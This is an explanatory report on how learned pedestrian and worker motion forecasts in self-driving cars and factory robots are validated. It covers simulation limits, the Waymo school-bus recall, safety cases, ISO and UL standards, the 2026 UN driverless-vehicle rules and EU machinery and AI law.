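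A learned forecast and a learned simulator are often trained on the same recordings, so they can be wrong in the same way. In the earlier merging example, a forecaster learned from recordings that 98% of drivers give way, although only 65% would if the car pushed in every time. A simulator trained on those recordings would also make 98% give way. If the car pushed in 1,000 times, about 20 drivers would refuse in simulation, compared with about 350 on the road. The simulated results would match the mistaken forecast, and running more simulations would not reveal the error.

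By the rule of three, three billion simulated miles without a death show that deaths are rare in the simulation, but not necessarily on real roads. If simulated children run into the road a tenth as often as real ones, the true rate of such collisions could be ten times the simulated rate, and running more miles would not reveal the difference.

Engineers can avoid part of this problem by simulating only what happens after a child runs out, and taking the frequency of such events from road data. They can also train the simulator on different recordings, or write some dangerous behaviour by hand. None of these methods helps with a hazard that nobody has recorded or thought of.

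Most checks of realism compare simulated behaviour with recordings that were not used to build the simulator. For example, entrants in Waymo's public challenge for simulated road users submit 32 possible futures for each recorded scene. Their score depends on how probable the recorded speeds, distances and collisions are, given the spread among the 32. This can reveal simulated people who walk too fast or keep too far apart, but rare behaviour hardly affects the score. The recorded people were also reacting to the recorded car, so the test is weak evidence of how they would respond to a car running new software.

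A stricter check of a simulator is to have it predict the fleet's crashes before they happen. Waymo drove about 50 million miles between its last two reports, enough for roughly 34 injury crashes at its usual rate. Chance alone would shift that number by up to about a third, so the company could detect a simulator whose prediction was wrong by half. But at its usual rate Waymo would expect only about one serious-injury crash every six months, which is too few to check the simulator's predictions of the injuries that matter most.

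### Did the school-bus update work?

NHTSA's November 2026 query into Waymo's school-bus recall shows the same difficulty with a single known fault. According to the recall documents quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the fault came from a software release on 20 August 2025. After a car stopped for a school bus, its software could classify the car as holding up the bus and make it drive on while the red lights were still flashing.

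Waymo finished updating its cars by 17 November. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT, a Texas television station, that the updates had brought performance "to a level better than human drivers in this important area". His statement included no rate for Waymo or for human drivers. By 5 December, Austin's school district had counted 20 violations, at least one after the updates, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*.

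If the first 19 violations all came before the fix, Austin had about 1.5 a week. At that rate, two weeks without a violation would have been enough to show, with 95% confidence, that violations had become less frequent. Showing a 90% drop would have taken 20 school weeks without one, more than half a school year. Waymo could rerun the recorded violations in simulation within days, but like Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, that would test only whether the update fixed the recorded cases.

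The update did not remove the problem, since NHTSA found that most of the incidents came after it, but it may still have made them less frequent. The faulty software was on the road for about 13 weeks before the fix was complete, and nearly a year passed between the fix and the query, while the fleet's mileage grew. Calculating a rate would require the number of times a Waymo car met a stopped school bus, which neither NHTSA nor Waymo has published.

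Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, a period of roughly 24 school weeks. That would be strong evidence of improvement if Austin's rate was typical and someone reported every violation. But a violation leads to a citation only if a witness or camera catches it, and Waymo kept changing its software, so the lack of citations since March cannot show that the November update worked.

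### Hours beside a robot

There is no public figure for factories and warehouses comparable to Waymo's mileage. US employers' yearly injury summaries give the total hours worked at a site, so a warehouse's injury rate combines robot collisions with falls and strained backs. The useful figure would be the hours people spend within reach of a moving robot. Bajrami and colleagues came close to measuring this by filming two robot cells for several shifts, but they could not publish the full data.

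Companies could collect these hours more easily than carmakers, because a robot's controller can log its running time and a scanner can log when someone is near. But in the workplace that Thumm and colleagues simulated, the worker was in the arm's path for 2.3 minutes of every hour, so three million clean hours of running time would include only about 115,000 in which a wrong forecast could have led to contact.

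Operating hours from different factory sites are also harder to combine than road miles. Waymo's cars share their software and much of their hardware, while a thousand robot arms may work in a thousand cells with different tools, layouts and working habits. A clean record in those cells is weak evidence that an arm will be safe in a new one where a worker hands it parts all day.

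## The safety case, standards and law

No single piece of evidence shows that a learned forecast is safe enough, and a convincing road record takes years to build. A company that wants to launch sooner has to combine the evidence it has and explain why it is enough, in a document called a safety case. Britain has required one for every offshore oil and gas installation since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Vehicle regulators are now adopting safety cases for self-driving cars, while factories mostly grade each protective function by its failure rate.

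### A short safety case for a pedestrian forecast

A safety case consists of a claim, evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle engineering company, describes the argument as the part that shows the evidence, taken together, is complete enough.

Suppose a car keeps its speed past people waiting at the kerb as long as a learned model forecasts that they will stay there. Its maker might claim that, on mapped city streets in daylight, this behaviour causes at most one collision with a waiting pedestrian per million hours of driving. The argument for this claim breaks a collision into four events that must all happen. The figures here are invented for illustration.

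| Event | Rate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The car passes a waiting pedestrian | 20 an hour | Driving logs |
| The pedestrian steps out | 1 in 1,000 | Recorded traffic |
| The model forecasts this too late for normal braking | 1 in 200 | 600 recorded cases, none forecast too late |
| The safety check brakes but cannot prevent a collision | 1 in 100 | Simulation and track tests |

Multiplying the four rates gives 10⁻⁶ an hour, the claimed limit. The third rate comes from the rule of three, by which 600 cases without a miss support a miss rate below 3/600. At one such case every 50 hours, collecting 600 takes 30,000 hours of driving.

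The last row is the weakest part of the argument. Its tests assume that the safety check knows where the pedestrian is, which may be false if the check and the forecaster share a detector. If lost detections cause one in ten late forecasts, the check fails in about 11% of late forecasts instead of 1%, and the collision rate is nearly eleven times the claimed rate. The maker could give the check its own sensor and show by testing that this sensor and the forecaster's detector rarely miss the same person.

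The second and third rows also assume that people behave around this car as they did in the recordings.

A real safety case is much longer than this example. The templates alone in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) fill 135 pages. One template covers a design like the example's, in which a monitor supervises a learned component.

### Tracing requirements to code

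ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of car electronics, deals with faults such as a broken sensor or a programming error. Engineers write down what each function must do and split this into detailed software requirements. They link every requirement to the code that fulfils it and the tests that check it, so a reviewer can find out why any line of code is there. For the most critical functions, the tests should also exercise every statement and branch in the code.

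A neural network's code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, so a single test input runs nearly all of it. A test with one pedestrian can therefore reach almost full code coverage while giving almost no evidence of how the network will handle another. The network's output depends on its weights, and none of the 140,000 weights in *Snapshot* individually implements a requirement such as "expect a running child to keep running".

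Requirements are also hard to write, because nobody can describe how people move in enough detail to program it. Engineers use learning for the same reason. The training data then serve as much of the specification, and a kind of behaviour missing from the data is like a missing requirement. Retraining to fix one fault can change every weight, so engineers have to repeat all the tests, whereas changing one hand-written rule often affects only some of them.

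One advantage of hand-written forecasts is that people can inspect the rules, but a reviewer notices a missing case only by thinking of it. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's rules did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Inspection is more useful after a failure. Uber's engineers could find the rules responsible and change them, while the engineers of a learned model can usually only retrain it and test whether the fault is gone. Both kinds of forecast need testing against situations their designers did not think of.

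### Three road standards

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, a subject called safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). For example, a forecaster that runs as designed but wrongly expects a towed pickup to move along its own heading has a "functional insufficiency" under the standard. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such failures and sort situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They redesign the system or restrict its use to deal with the known hazards, and test widely to find the unknown ones, until the remaining risk is acceptable. Each company has to decide and justify how much risk is acceptable.

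On 8 July 2026, the US regulator NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars about vehicles that had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances or failed to respond to flares and traffic cones. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the agency treated these failures as a functional insufficiency rather than as rare edge cases.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that use artificial intelligence. PAS stands for publicly available specification, a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. It requires engineers to set safety requirements for the learned component itself, such as the 1 in 200 in the example. They also have to specify what the datasets must contain, check them for gaps and errors, test the model on separate data and monitor its performance after release. The company chooses the permitted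 miss rate.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product. Its long lists of topics include machine learning, maintenance and the behaviour of people nearby, and the case has to cover each topic or justify leaving it out. An independent assessor reviews the case. The company also has to choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim still holds in use. In the example, one indicator would be the share of pedestrians stepping out whose movement the model forecast too late. If it rose to 1 in 50, the claim would have failed even if nobody had been hurt.

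Some indicators apply to the whole car. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), an online index of vehicle-regulation documents, summarizes tests that the European Commission presented in October 2026. The tests used human driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The time left before a collision at current speeds scored 0.83. A company can use such measurements to detect danger before injuries accumulate, but cannot tell from them whether the forecast, the detector or the planner is at fault.

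A company can follow all three standards and still be wrong about its miss rate. The standards require the company to state the rate and give its reasons, so that others can challenge them.

### The UN rules of June 2026

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that sets international vehicle standards, adopted its first rules for fully driverless cars on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. There are two texts with largely the same technical content but different legal force. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains the difference:

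- **UN Regulation No. 185** falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognize one another's approvals.
- **Global Technical Regulation No. 26** falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template, and each country decides whether to put it into its own law.

Both apply to systems that do all the driving under stated conditions, including those that can hand control back to a person. The manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and controlling risks from development until the cars leave service. It must also submit a safety case with evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. After approval, it must monitor its cars, report safety-relevant events to the authorities and update its hazard analysis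 with what it learns. The cars must also record data for investigators.

The system must be free of unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. The draft sets no numerical performance limits and prescribes no technology, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the rules rely more on management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

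A learned forecast does not have to pass a separate test. The manufacturer has to show that the whole car copes with reasonably foreseeable situations, and the forecast matters to the extent that this argument depends on it. The authority also examines whether the simulation is credible, so it can ask whether the simulated pedestrians were trained on the same recordings as the forecasting model.

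The manufacturer has considerable freedom in making the comparison with a careful driver. Under proposed guidance summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, a company explains how it defines such a driver, and no single method is presumed better. The assessor has to check choices such as the simulated driver's response time and approach speed. Waymo's comparison for the Santa Monica crash depended on these choices.

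### When the rules take effect

Regulation No. 185 will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the 1958 agreement object. The United Nations (2026) gave them six months to do so in a notice dated 30 July 2026. Individual countries can still decline to apply the regulation. UN News (2026) reported that it would probably enter into force in about a month, but the treaty procedure takes longer. The EU already has a rule for approving fully automated vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), and Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add the UN regulation to its approval system.

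The United States supported the global text, but its support does not change US law. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal safety standard covers automated driving. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that, under the 1998 agreement, a country that decides it cannot adopt a text sends the World Forum a written explanation. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its regulations.

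NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance. In July 2026 it asked for comments on possible chapters, including one on safety cases, and it is accepting them until 31 July 2027. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) has also proposed renewing NHTSA's crash-reporting requirement for three years in a reduced form.

China helped lead the work on the global draft and is writing a national regulation. Its representative told a UN session in January 2026 that the national regulation would build on the global draft and add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A manufacturer that sells in all three markets may therefore need approval in Europe, must certify its own cars in the United States, and will face additional requirements in China.

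### Objections and unfinished parts

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, supported adoption of the global text but criticized much of it. It objected that nobody can yet measure a "competent and careful human driver", and that the draft does not specify how many foreseeable situations are enough. It considered the requirement that the car's driving "shall not cause collisions" impossible to guarantee because of hidden pedestrians and stopping distances. It also wrote that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the text expects.

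Some of these objections partly serve the Alliance's own interests, since it also wants less documentation and no approval before launch. The objection about capacity is harder to dismiss. An assessor of the example case would need to know how the 600 recorded pedestrians were chosen and whether the detector and the safety check fail together. A reviewer without the time or skill to find out can check only that the document is complete.

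The drafters know they have more work to do on learned systems. Japan proposed in October 2026 that the group examine end-to-end systems, because outsiders have limited insight into their decisions and accident investigators may struggle to find a root cause. The Netherlands proposed an AI management system covering how a company handles data, develops models and controls changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Companies would then not need special tests for AI or a new approval for every model update. That suits companies that retrain often, but their own procedures would have to catch an update like the one behind Cruise's bus collision. Another UN group plans a reference document on AI in vehicles for June 2027.

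A British paper from the same round of meetings lists requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that have no matching requirement. The FIA, which represents motoring organisations around the world, describes the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* as the beginning of an evolving framework, not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

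### Learned safety functions in European factories

The EU's Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It covers many kinds of machines, including robot arms and warehouse vehicles. For most machines, the manufacturer may still check its own product and declare that it meets the requirements. For six categories, including vehicle lifts, an independent body appointed by a member state has to assess the product, even if the manufacturer has followed every relevant standard.

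Two of the six cover safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such systems built in. The rule applies only if the learned part performs a safety function. The forecast in the Milan experiment would not need this assessment because it only chose the robot's next task. In the system that Thumm and colleagues built, the forecast does perform a safety function.

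It is less clear whether the rule covers that system, because its weights are fixed after training and the regulation does not define "self-evolving". Read literally, the term describes a system whose behaviour keeps changing in use, which would exclude a frozen model. But the preamble's reasons for outside assessment include such systems' dependence on data and their opacity, and a frozen network has both properties. The text alone does not settle the question, so the cautious course is to have the model assessed.

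The literal reading would also produce odd results. It could exempt a frozen network with millions of weights from outside assessment, but not a small learned model that adjusts itself slightly each day. The online rule of Dixit and colleagues, which widens or narrows the region around a frozen forecast, would be a borderline case. Separately, replacing the network later can require a new assessment if the manufacturer did not plan the change and it increases the risk, because it can then count as a substantial modification.

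The regulation also requires a machine with self-evolving behaviour to stay within its defined task and movement space, and its software to record data on safety-related decisions and keep them for a year. If these records include the forecasts, they could help an investigator find out whether a wrong forecast injured a worker.

Assessors still have few criteria for testing a learned safety function. ISO 13849-1 has no requirements specific to AI, and ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in safety functions, sets no binding requirements.

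### The Digital Omnibus and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties such as risk management, data quality and human oversight on high-risk systems. An AI safety component counts as high-risk if the product falls under certain EU laws and needs outside assessment. Machinery law was one of those laws, so a learned safety function in a robot would have had to meet both sets of rules. Whether the AI Act's duties applied would also have depended partly on the meaning of "self-evolving".

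The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, removed most of this overlap. The AI Act's high-risk duties no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission can instead add requirements for AI to the machinery rules, taking account of those in the AI Act. The Act similarly already left AI requirements for cars to vehicle-approval law.

Manufacturers gain a single procedure and one assessor, but workers' protection now depends on how much of the AI Act the Commission carries over. The Act's requirements on training data matter most for motion forecasts.

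### Robots that have to balance

Factory safety rules largely assume that a robot is safe once it has stopped and its motors have no power. But a robot that balances on two legs or two wheels falls over without power. If a 1.6-metre robot toppled like a rigid pole, its top would hit the floor at nearly 7 m/s, and it could reach anyone within about 1.6 metres.

Such a robot needs to stay powered until it reaches a stable position, for example by kneeling. If that takes two seconds, a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 metres. Adding the 1.6 metres that the robot could fall gives a separation distance of 4.8 metres, compared with 1.31 metres for the earlier robot arm. The balance controller is also part of the safety function, and engineers increasingly train such controllers instead of writing them by hand.

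ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap by setting safety requirements for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance on legs or wheels. ISO began work on it in 2025 and was still drafting it in 2026. Until it is finished, a manufacturer has to argue for its own definition of a safe stop or keep people out of the robot's reach, for example with a fence.

### An argued case or a failure rate

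A road authority approves the whole car based on a safety argument. In a factory, engineers show separately that each safety function meets a required failure rate, a number that an outsider can check. The factory method is also economical, because a scanner certified once can protect thousands of cells, with roughly the same failure rate in each.

A learned forecast has no such rate that carries over from one setting to another. Thumm and colleagues' figure of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ held only for their simulated workplace and for movements like those of their test subject. A certificate giving that number would mislead the next buyer unless it also stated these conditions. Checking whether a new workplace meets them requires an argument about its people and tasks, which is close to a safety case.

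The factory method also favours simple components. Engineers can show that a laser scanner reaches level d, so they install one and leave the learned camera system out of the safety function. This protects workers well but gives up much of the speed that a forecast could add.

A safety case can cover a learned component and its surroundings together, including the ways a detector, a forecast and a safety check can fail at once. It can also address situations where a car has no safe way to stop. Its main weakness is that the company seeking approval writes it. In 2006, a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan and killed 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, should have caught the danger. The people who prepared it had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because of its long service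 record.

The 1958 agreement provides for mutual recognition of approvals, so a careless approval in one country can put a car on the roads of many others. In-service reporting offers another check, but only after people have been exposed to the car.

Each sector could adopt practices from the other. A road authority could require a number and a confidence level for each step of the safety argument, and a separately tested braking channel wherever a claim depends on one, as factories do for their more critical functions. A factory that uses a forecast to shorten the safe distance could record which workers and tasks the calibration covered, and which changes, such as a new shift pattern, would invalidate the figure.
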